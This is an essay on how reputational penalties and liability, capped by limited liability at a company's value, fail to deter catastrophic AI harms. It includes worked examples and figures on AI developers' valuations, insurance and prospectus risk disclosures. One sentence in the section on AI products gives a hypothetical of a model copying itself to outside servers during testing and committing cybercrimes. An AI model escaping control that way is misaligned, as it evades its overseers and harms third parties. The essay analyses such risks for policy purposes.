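# Bounded reputational penalties and catastrophic harms from AI

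## How reputation and liability are meant to keep companies careful

A company that makes something dangerous has two financial reasons to make it safer. Customers may leave after an accident, and courts may order the company to pay for the damage. Economists have studied both pressures for decades, mostly in industries such as cars, drugs, food and chemicals. Both now come up in debates about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies have valuable reputations and customers who can go elsewhere. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a serious AI failure could cost other people many times that sum. Companies also lose reputation mostly for failures that people have already seen, so the threat of losing it does little to prevent a disaster that has not happened yet.

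### Reputation as a repeated game

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes a game between a seller and a buyer. In each period, the seller decides whether to make an effort that costs e, which is less than 1. The product works only if the seller makes the effort, and the buyer will pay 1 for a working product but considers a failed one worthless. The buyer has to pay before finding out whether the product works. If the two meet only once, the seller receives the same payment either way and saves e by not making the effort. The buyer expects this and offers nothing, so they never make a trade that would have benefited both.

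Repeated sales can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose buyers pay 1 each period as long as the product has always worked, and never return after a failure. An honest seller spends e on effort and earns 1 − e every period. If a dollar due next period is worth δ (delta) dollars today, those earnings are worth (1 − e)/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who cheats earns 1 once. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating when δ is at least as large as e. If effort costs 0.6 and δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 4 and cheating is worth 1. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because the seller doubts it will be in business for long, honesty is worth only 0.8, and the seller cheats.

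*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) had earlier examined what this requires of prices. It assumes that managers care only about money, no courts enforce promises, and customers freely tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all. Even then, the firm has no reason to keep quality up if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the sales it would lose bring in no profit. A seller stays honest only if it earns a steady margin above the costs it could recover by leaving the business and that future margin is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

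Customers can take away a company's future profit. Expected future profit is the main part of firm value, which is what a company is worth to its owners. The reputational penalty is the firm value a company loses, apart from fines and damages, because customers, staff, lenders or partners trust it less.

Cabral also allows for bad luck, where a well-made product still breaks with probability α (alpha). Buyers who left forever after one breakdown would drive every honest seller out of business, so they do better to stay away for a while and then come back. The condition for honesty gets stricter, though, because δ now has to exceed e/(1 − α). If effort is still 0.6 and one good product in five breaks, δ has to exceed 0.75 rather than 0.6.

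These models assume that only the buyer gets hurt and that bad work comes to light almost immediately. In Cabral's model, a neglected product always fails, and in Klein and Leffler's, all customers know by the next period if a firm has cheated. These assumptions are reasonable for a hamburger or a washing machine, but not for a laboratory accident that happens once in fifty years and injures people who never bought anything.

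### Damages and the right amount of precaution

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. A driver who speeds home saves ten minutes, while pedestrians bear much of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes the central problem of frontier AI as an externality, because training and deploying the most advanced systems creates risks that fall largely on people other than the developer, such as the risk that a system helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it, and the law of damages is one way to do that.

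A precaution is anything costly that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a smoke alarm. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of breaking a neighbour's $500 window is an expected harm of $5. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that spending, and h for the harm. The law should aim for the level of care that minimises x + p(x)h, the total cost to everybody. That means spending more on precaution until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm, counting everyone the accident would hurt.

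Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $10 million of damage. With no precautions, the yearly chance of an accident is 5%, so the expected harm is $500,000. Spending $100,000 on precautions cuts the chance to 2%, and the total of precaution and expected harm falls to $300,000. Spending $250,000 cuts the chance to 1%, but the total rises to $350,000 because the extra $150,000 prevents only $100,000 of expected harm. Efficient precaution usually leaves some risk, and here it means spending $100,000 and accepting a 2% yearly chance of an accident.

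Under strict liability, the plant pays for any accident it causes, so its costs match society's and it chooses the $100,000 option on its own. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets that standard at the efficient level, the plant again spends $100,000, because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability. A similar test in American law, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident times the loss, PL. *Legal Theory* plots the two as curves, with the best level of care where their combined cost is lowest.

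Shavell notes that a court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine what proper care would have been and whether the company took it. Negligence therefore misses whatever judges cannot easily build into a standard of care, such as Shavell's example of research and development. This matters for AI because much of the work that could make systems safer is research. Damages also have to rise if victims can trace the harm to its source only some of the time. If half of all injurers escape liability, the other half must pay double to keep the incentive the same.

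All of this assumes that the company can pay. Suppose the plant can raise only $2 million. Its expected payments are then $100,000 with no precautions and $40,000 with the $100,000 option. The owners skip the precaution because it costs $100,000 and saves them only $60,000. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Shavell notes that firms often cause harms well above their assets. Such firms have too little reason to reduce risk and too much reason to take on risky activities.

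### Where reputation works well

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that, for many ordinary products, customers may be better than courts at keeping companies careful. They give three examples of how buyers react to safety scares. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996, when bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69% within three years after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Buyers had reacted to what they believed about Audi's cars, but a government study later blamed the drivers.

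A reputation for safety can also earn a company money. Tylenol's maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons, and it won back a 24% market share before the end of the year. Volvo has charged more for its cars because of its crash test results. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay for the guard, and the manufacturer will fit it without the threat of a lawsuit.

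Lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell report that for each dollar reaching the victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. The safety gains can also be hard to detect. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, and researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak where market pressure and regulation are already strong, as they often are for widely sold goods.

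The conditions on Polinsky and Shavell's argument matter more here than its conclusion. Customers respond weakly when losses are small, infrequent, hard to trace to a product, delayed by years, or concealed. They may not respond at all when the victims are strangers. A pizzeria that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, but one whose delivery drivers hit pedestrians probably will not. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. Revenue is a rough measure for an oil company, since it moves with the price of oil, but the figures show no sign of a boycott large enough to matter. Polinsky and Shavell themselves find the case for liability stronger when the harm is to strangers.

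AI products can harm both customers and third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare. A chatbot that gives a user bad advice does a small harm to a customer. A coding agent whose bug shuts down a major technology platform does a large harm, but the victims still include a paying customer with reason to complain. A model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it harms third parties, who have no dealings with the developer and so no business to take away. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents of this last kind.

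### Who counts on reputation in AI

AI developers believe, at least in part, that the market rewards safety. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Anthropic's Daniela Amodei said, as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. A Fortune profile of the company has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". This is plausible for faults that business customers run into every week. A bank has an obvious reason to change supplier if its AI tool leaks client data, and the supplier knows this.

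The incentive may be too weak at the top of the supply chain, even for everyday faults. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because part of the value its safety work creates goes to others. This fits Klein and Leffler's point that a company maintains quality when it stands to keep the profit from doing so.

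Voluntary safety commitments also depend on reputation, since a developer that breaks a public promise risks mainly embarrassment and lost trust. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well they work over the long term. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that such commitments are a start, but that real safety will need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

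### The argument in three steps

The case against relying on these pressures for catastrophic risks concerns only financial incentives. People who run an AI company may want to avoid a disaster for other reasons.

Limited liability caps the penalty for shareholders, who can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in a restaurant chain that then poisons hundreds of diners can lose the $1,000, but the diners have no claim on the shareholder's house. Once the company's value is gone, customers and courts can take nothing more from its owners. Trout notes that for a rich company, this limit matters only in a very large catastrophe.

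The second step is that AI could cause harm of that size. Weil gives an invented example of a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss, in which an AI system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $2 billion. A developer worth $100 billion would face an expected loss of at most $200 million from the same risk, so on financial grounds alone it would pay no more than a tenth of what the precaution is worth to everyone. Victims could not recover the difference in court afterwards, because the award would bankrupt the company or, in Weil's worse case, the courts would no longer be functioning.

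Harms like these are sometimes called "unbounded". Any actual harm is finite, but its size is not limited by what the company can lose. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to sue, pay damages or take their business elsewhere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or higher.

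A developer that runs Weil's 0.2% risk will avoid a catastrophe 499 times in 500, and from outside it will look much like a developer that paid to remove the risk. Customers have almost nothing to react to until a catastrophe happens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies similarly have less incentive to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source.

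## Why the penalty stops at the company's value

Limited liability puts a ceiling on what shareholders can lose, and a little algebra shows how much that ceiling weakens their reasons to be careful. Write p for the yearly probability of a catastrophe, H for the harm it would do, and V for the value of the company that might cause it. Society's expected loss is pH. If the penalty never exceeds the harm, the owners' expected loss is at most

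p × min(H, V),

where min(H, V) is the smaller of the two amounts. When a catastrophe would do less harm than the company is worth, a court could in principle make the owners pay for all of it. When it would do more, the owners lose the company and the victims bear the rest. The owners may also lose less than the maximum, since victims sometimes fail to prove their case and customers sometimes come back.

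Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, and each year there is a 1% chance that one of its AI systems does $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 billion a year. The owners' expected loss is at most $17.5 billion, or 17.5 cents for every dollar of expected harm. A precaution that halved the probability would be worth $50 billion a year to society but at most $8.75 billion to the owners. If it cost $20 billion a year, buying it would leave society $30 billion better off and the owners at least $11.25 billion worse off, so they would not buy it on financial grounds.

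The owners would buy the same precaution for $5 billion, because it makes them less likely to lose a $1.75 trillion company. They would not buy it at a price between $8.75 billion and $50 billion, even though it would be worth the money to society as a whole. This range widens as the possible harm grows. If H were $20 trillion, halving the probability would be worth $100 billion a year to society but still only $8.75 billion to the owners.

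The owners have even less incentive to take precautions that make a catastrophe smaller. Suppose the company could halve H by building a faster way to shut down every copy of a system that has gone wrong. Society would again gain $50 billion a year, but the owners would gain nothing, because the remaining $5 trillion of harm would still bankrupt the company. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent the death toll from rising further.

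The owners may even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. If a different design cut the yearly probability of harm from 1% to 0.8% but doubled the harm to $20 trillion, society's expected loss would rise from $100 billion to $160 billion, while the owners' expected loss would fall from $17.5 billion to $14 billion.

Other people bear the harm that the company cannot pay for. In the example, victims could collect at most $1.75 trillion and would have to absorb the other $8.25 trillion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, treats this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when other people bear part of the cost. Friedman argues that a company with too little money to pay for its accidents already has something like free insurance from the public.

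### One fund for every penalty

A developer that causes a disaster may face lawsuits, fines and the loss of its customers. For accidents of moderate size, these penalties add up. Suppose an accident costs the $1.75 trillion company $200 billion in damages, $50 billion in fines and $300 billion in lost business. The owners lose $550 billion, more than half of it through the reputational penalty of lost business. The total can exceed the harm done, as it did when Audi lost most of its American sales over a supposed fault that investigators later attributed to driver error.

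However, damages (D), fines (F) and the reputational penalty (R) all come out of the company's value (V), so the owners lose min(D + F + R, V). In the $10 trillion catastrophe, damages alone are enough to take all $1.75 trillion of that value. If customers leave first and destroy $600 billion of it, the courts can take only the remaining $1.15 trillion. The owners still lose $1.75 trillion, but the victims receive less.

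Reputational damage can still bring the owners' loss closer to the company's full value. Victims of an engineered disease might never prove which AI system helped design it, but customers might suspect one company's system and leave. A company that expected to escape liability in court would then still face a loss. But even if every customer left, the owners would lose no more than the company's value, so adding reputational damage to liability does not raise the most they can lose.

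Reputation also affects how large a claim the company can survive. Much of a technology company's value is goodwill, the part that depends on things like customers' trust and staff who want to stay, and little of that would survive a bankruptcy. In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) imagines a company worth $800 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Baker supposes that a $400 billion claim would destroy the company, so any larger claim would have the same effect. The company's expected loss is then $40 million ($400 billion times the probability), compared with $500 million for society.

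That calculation understates what the owners stand to lose. If a $400 billion claim destroys an $800 billion company, the owners lose $800 billion, and their expected loss is $80 million. If goodwill is fragile, a smaller claim can destroy the company, but the most the owners can lose is still $800 billion.

The lower breaking point does weaken the owners' financial incentive to limit harm. Suppose a precaution would cut the harm in the main example from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. If the company could pay out its full value in damages, it would survive the smaller disaster with $750 billion left, and the precaution would be worth $7.5 billion a year to the owners. If half its value would be lost in a bankruptcy, any award above $875 billion would bankrupt it. The precaution would then be worth nothing to the owners, even though it would prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

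Limited liability protects a parent company as it does any other shareholder of a subsidiary. If a group worth $3 trillion builds its AI systems in a subsidiary worth $300 billion, victims can normally collect only from the subsidiary. But customers can stop buying everything the group sells, so the reputational penalty could be much larger than any damages, though the group's own value would still limit it.

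### Care under strict liability and under negligence

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that under strict liability, a company that cannot pay more than V spends too little on care. It chooses the spending, x, that minimises x + p(x)V instead of the full cost to society, x + p(x)H, so it spends less on care when it is worth less.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much safety costs. Suppose the $1.75 trillion company can spend any amount on safety, and each additional fixed sum halves the remaining risk. The table compares what the owners would spend each year with what would be best for society if each halving cost $1 billion, $5 billion or $20 billion.

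| Cost of each halving | Owners spend | Best for society | Yearly risk the owners leave | Yearly risk at the best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 0.08% | 0.014% |
| $5 billion | $6.4 billion | $19 billion | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| $20 billion | nothing | $36 billion | 1% | 0.29% |

When safety is cheap, as in the first row, the owners spend more than half of the right amount but still leave 5.7 times as much risk as they should. That multiple is H divided by V, and it holds whenever the owners spend anything, because they stop when another dollar of safety saves *them* a dollar. When safety is expensive, they spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves them only about 61 cents.

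Baker finds the same pattern in a model with diminishing returns to safety spending. The company spends $13.3 million, well over a third of the best amount, $35.2 million. This leaves about $109 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million if it spent the best amount. (Baker's own figure of $122 million appears to include the money spent.) A developer's safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how much avoidable risk remains, since the last part of the spending can prevent much of the harm.

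Under negligence, a company that meets the legal standard of care owes nothing. Suppose the courts treat the precaution that halves the probability of a catastrophe as part of that standard. A company that skips it faces a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $17.5 billion. Taking the precaution removes that expected loss, because the company keeps its business even if a catastrophe happens. The owners will therefore pay up to $17.5 billion for the precaution, twice what they would pay under strict liability.

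Shavell's general result is that a company will meet the negligence standard if its assets exceed a threshold that is lower than the full harm. A company with assets below the threshold ignores the standard and takes the same inadequate care as it would under strict liability. If the precaution costs $20 billion, the threshold is $2 trillion under negligence, while under strict liability a company would have to be worth $4 trillion to buy it. The company in the example is worth less than either amount. If the precaution cost $15 billion, the company would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability.

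This advantage depends on the careful company surviving the catastrophe, and its customers may leave even if a court rules that it took proper care. In that case, the company buys the precaution at $15 billion only if a catastrophe would cost it less than $500 billion in lost business, about 29% of its value. If it expects to lose more, it does better to skip the precaution and accept the risk. A harsh enough reputational penalty can thus undo some of the benefit of a negligence rule, because the company has less to gain from being found careful if it will be ruined either way.

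Negligence law also encourages only the precautions that courts ask about. Weil compares the problem to driving a large car. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip called for such a heavy vehicle. Similarly, Weil expects that a developer that did the usual training and testing would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards and used the model to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards might fail.

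The most important precaution may be to delay releasing a system until it is safer. Suppose releasing one earns the company $30 billion a year, benefits nobody else, and creates the same 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm. On average, society loses $70 billion a year, but under strict liability the owners still gain $12.5 billion, so they go ahead. If the courts consider only how carefully the company tested the system, and not whether it should have released it, a company that passes the test can keep nearly the whole $30 billion. Weil prefers strict liability for advanced AI partly because it covers decisions like this, but the ceiling limits strict liability too.

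### Preventing a disaster and containing one

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) show in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that the effect of the ceiling depends on what a precaution changes. A precaution may make an accident less likely, less severe, or both. A company may also have separate precautions for each purpose, and must then decide how to divide its money between them.

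If care affects only the probability of an accident, the owners spend too little, as in the table above. If it affects only the severity, they tend either to make no effort to limit the harm or to make the full effort that society would want. Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion saves them nothing, but once the harm is below the company's value, each further dollar of harm avoided saves them a dollar whenever an accident happens, so their incentive to reduce it further matches society's. They make the full effort only if the savings from reducing the harm below the company's value cover the cost of the whole programme, including the part that only brings the harm down to that value.

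The owners also undervalue a measure that reduces both the probability and the size of the harm, because reducing the harm saves them nothing until it falls below V. Suppose better monitoring halves the probability and also halves the harm, because staff catch problems earlier. Society's expected loss falls from $100 billion to $25 billion a year, a gain of $75 billion. The owners gain $8.75 billion, the same as if the monitoring had halved only the probability.

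The results are stranger when the company can buy the two precautions separately. Suppose prevention costs $6 billion a year and halves the probability. Containment costs $8 billion a year and cuts the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. To keep the sums simple, assume the company could pay out its full value in damages. The next table shows the cost of each choice plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars a year.

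| Choice | Total for the owners | Total for society |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.5 | 100 |
| Prevention only | 14.75 | 56 |
| Containment only | 18 | 18 |
| Both | 19 | 19 |

Society does best with containment alone. Once containment has cut the harm to $1 trillion, halving the probability saves only $5 billion a year, less than the $6 billion that prevention costs. The owners do best by paying for prevention and skipping containment, which leaves society $38 billion a year worse off than under the best plan. Someone who looked only at the prevention budget might conclude that the company was being too cautious, because it spends more on prevention than is best for society.

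This suggests considering AI developers' prevention and containment work separately. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is mainly prevention. Limiting how many hospitals or power grids depend on the same model and keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly are mainly containment. If the worst outcome would bankrupt the company anyway, it has some financial motive for prevention but may have none for containment. However, many measures do some of both, and a developer may still have commercial reasons to build a quick shutdown because it also helps in small accidents that the company would have to pay for.

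### When a company may take too much care

So far, we have treated safety spending as separate from the money that would go to victims, but in practice both come from the same company. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that this can lead a company that might go bankrupt to take too much care rather than too little.

Victims end up paying for part of a company's precautions. If a company spends $1 million on safety and then has an accident that bankrupts it, the owners are no worse off for having spent the money, because it would otherwise have gone to the victims. The owners bear the cost only if no such accident happens, so their expected cost is less than $1 million.

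For example, a small company might be worth $10 million and have a 50% chance of an accident that would do $12 million of harm. A precaution costing $1.5 million would reduce the chance to 40%. That would prevent $1.2 million of expected harm, so the precaution would cost society more than it saves. Without it, the owners have a 50% chance of keeping $10 million, which is worth $5 million to them. With it, they have a 60% chance of keeping $8.5 million, which is worth $5.1 million, so they buy it.

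This example depends on a very likely accident and a harm only slightly larger than the company's value. Neither is true of a rare catastrophe that would cost several times what a company is worth. With the discount on safety, the owners in the main example would pay at most about $8.79 billion to halve the probability, up from $8.75 billion, while society would pay $50 billion. The company would take too much care only if the yearly risk stayed above 82.5% even after the precaution. Beard's result shows that the ceiling does not always produce too little care, but the result barely changes the answer for the catastrophes people worry about with AI.

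### If the government might rescue the company

Limited liability caps the owners' loss at V, and their expected loss falls further if they think the government would save the company. Economists call the effect of an expected rescue a charity hazard, and Trout lists it with judgment-proofness among the distortions that limit what companies can lose.

Suppose the owners of the $1.75 trillion company believe there is a 40% chance that a government would step in after a catastrophe and leave them with half their stake. Their average loss in a catastrophe drops to $1.4 trillion, and their expected loss from $17.5 billion to $14 billion a year. Halving the probability of a catastrophe is now worth $7 billion to them, so they would no longer buy a precaution costing $8 billion, which they would have bought before.

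A rescue weakens shareholders' incentive to avoid harm only to the extent that they expect to keep some of their stake. If a government would keep the company's systems running but wipe out its shareholders, they would have as much to fear as before. If lenders expected the government to repay them in full, though, they would have less reason to ask about risk before lending.

A government might have reason to be generous to a leading AI developer. Friedman points out that a company responsible for a catastrophe might also be the one best placed to prevent the next, perhaps because it was close to a breakthrough in safety. If it failed, its staff and technology could pass to less careful companies or foreign rivals. Friedman raises this as a difficulty in deciding when other developers should start to share the bill, but it would be just as good an argument for a bailout. A developer that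 understood this could expect more lenient treatment as it became more important, which would weaken the penalty most for the companies whose failures could do the most harm.

Lawmakers can also lower the ceiling in advance. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear plants have to pay after an accident, and in return makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Weil argues that such a limit makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. In the main example, a legal cap would reduce the damages an AI developer could face from $1.75 trillion to, say, $100 billion. Customers could still take their business elsewhere, so reputation would add to the penalty in this case.

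### How the argument entered the AI debate

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have accepted the basic reasoning. In May 2026, Dean Ball wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and liability often do a poor job of reducing catastrophic tail risks, and that such risks often call for deliberate regulation. He was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find security holes in software. His argument does not come from a general distrust of markets, since in the same essay he warns that an excessive government response could do more damage than a weak one, and proposes that private bodies under public supervision should do much of the checking.

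In a passage that Baker quotes, Ball imagines someone using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. A lawsuit for the full amount would take the company far past insolvency. Ball concludes that a company has "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so has a real cost today.

Baker replies that the incentive is large but smaller than it should be, and that the difference can be calculated. The formula supports Ball on limiting damage and Baker on prevention. Reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $4 trillion would be worth nothing to Anthropic's owners. But if the attack's yearly probability were 1%, halving it would be worth $4 billion a year to the owners and $25 billion to society. Four billion dollars would pay for a great deal of safety work, so "little incentive" understates the owners' incentive to prevent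 an attack.

Weil used the ceiling on penalties to criticise a position Anthropic had taken. In 2024 the company wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. It asked them to focus on deterrence, by holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and to rely less on enforcement before any harm had happened. Weil agreed that regulators would struggle to write good technical rules, but objected that deterrence cannot work for uninsurable risks. These are risks too large or too poorly understood for private insurers to cover, or ones after which nobody could collect on a claim. A company that has lost everything cannot pay more, however clearly the law assigns blame. Weil proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

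Weil's objection is strongest against a policy that relies only on payment after a catastrophe. Even then, the threat of losing an entire company still supports some prevention. With the figures in the main example, a developer would have a financial reason to buy any precaution that halved the risk for less than $8.75 billion a year. Whether that includes most useful precautions depends on what they cost, which the formula does not show.

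Friedman also starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and uses the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States for comparison. Friedman proposes that other developers pay what the responsible company cannot, while Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. Both also argue that this limit is only one of several reasons to expect too little precaution, and some of the other reasons make its effects worse.

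Competition is the clearest example. Friedman argues that a company risks falling behind its rivals if it moves money and computing power from building more capable systems to making them safer, and they don't. Suppose a precaution that halves the risk costs the company $5 billion a year, and the resulting delay loses it another $10 billion in profits to competitors. The owners turn it down because it costs them $15 billion, though they would have bought it if they had no rivals. The cost to society is closer to $5 billion, because most of the other $10 billion only moves from one company to another.

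Safety research has a similar problem. Friedman notes that many companies can use the same new alignment tool (one that helps keep an AI system's behaviour in line with what people intend), and that they may be able to copy it once it is released. Suppose five developers each face the risk in the main example, and one pays for a tool that halves the risk for all five. The tool is worth $250 billion a year to society, but its value to the owners of the company that paid for it is $8.75 billion plus whatever they can persuade the other four to pay.

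## How large the ceiling is beside possible AI harms

The $1.75 trillion company in the examples above is worth about as much as Anthropic was at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, was then worth $3.3 trillion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was worth $1.9 trillion, according to a ranking in Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026). OpenAI has no public share price, but private share sales in July implied a value of $908 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026). By December, OpenAI had lowered its valuation target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

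These values can change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December it was about 45% above the sale price, which implies a value near $2.2 trillion. The most that shareholders could lose had risen by more than $600 billion in under two weeks, though the harm the company's systems could do had presumably changed little.

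### Cash and expected profit

Most of Anthropic's value is profit that investors expect it to earn. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than 230 years to earn $1.75 trillion. OpenAI's value depends even more on expected profits. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Alphabet's advertising business, by contrast, already earns large profits and could keep earning them after an AI failure.

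Anthropic has at most about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, or 14% of a $1.75 trillion value. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that it held $122 billion before the share sale, while Mowshowitz puts the total at $131 billion. The sale and a private placement then raised $119.5 billion before expenses, though existing shareholders may have received part of it.

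A disaster that drove customers away would leave Anthropic's cash intact but destroy much of its expected profit. Suppose a court awarded victims $500 billion. Anthropic could pay with its $250 billion in cash and by selling new shares, as long as investors valued the rest of the business at $250 billion or more. The rest is worth $1.5 trillion today, so the company would become insolvent if the disaster destroyed more than five-sixths of that value. The owners would then lose their whole $1.75 trillion, and the victims would collect less than the court had awarded them.

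Anthropic has also promised much of its future income to suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which the company cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. If every customer left, it would owe suppliers more than it held in cash, even before compensating any victims. It could resell some of the capacity, which would reduce the shortfall. But Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that missing some of these payments could put the company in default on other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing. A disaster that interrupted its revenue could therefore ruin the company years before a court decided who was to blame.

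### Insurance and the October prospectus

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but the known policies are tiny compared with the possible harms. In October 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's insurance told the Financial Times that it covered up to $300 million of new AI risks. Another said the true figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Even $300 million would pay for less than a ten-thousandth of a $3.5 trillion disaster. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the same article that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models, and that they could not afford a mistake by one provider that caused losses for many clients at once.

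*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright case. That settlement was less than a thousandth of the company's current value. Ordinary business policies may not help future victims much either, because American state regulators have approved most of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

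In its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) prints the whole sentence, which has two qualifications that many headlines left out: the danger arises if developers build or run such systems without appropriate safeguards, and it is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

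Anthropic also warns that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a stronger statement, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for the harm a catastrophe could do. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money. The company lists liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust among the consequences of a severe incident.

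A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors can sue over risks it did not disclose. Anthropic's warnings therefore do not show how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and the passages reporters quote put no dollar figure on one. But the company has told its shareholders that a catastrophe could cost more than private insurance could pay. OpenAI has not made an equivalent document public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI has filed a draft confidentially and that its share sale is now likely next year.

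Limited liability caps investors' losses however large the harm, so those who bought the shares despite the warning may still have believed it.

### Contracts, subsidiaries and creditors

Developers also use contracts to limit what customers can claim. Under OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, a user could recover at most $100 or the amount paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 capped most claims at the fees a customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses.

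If every business customer claimed the maximum under a cap like Anthropic's, the total could not exceed one year's revenue. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its business customers together could claim only a few per cent of what the company is worth. They could punish it far more by taking their business elsewhere. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, particularly when someone has been hurt, and Anthropic is unsure how well its contracts would protect it. It has warned investors that AI agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable legal claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

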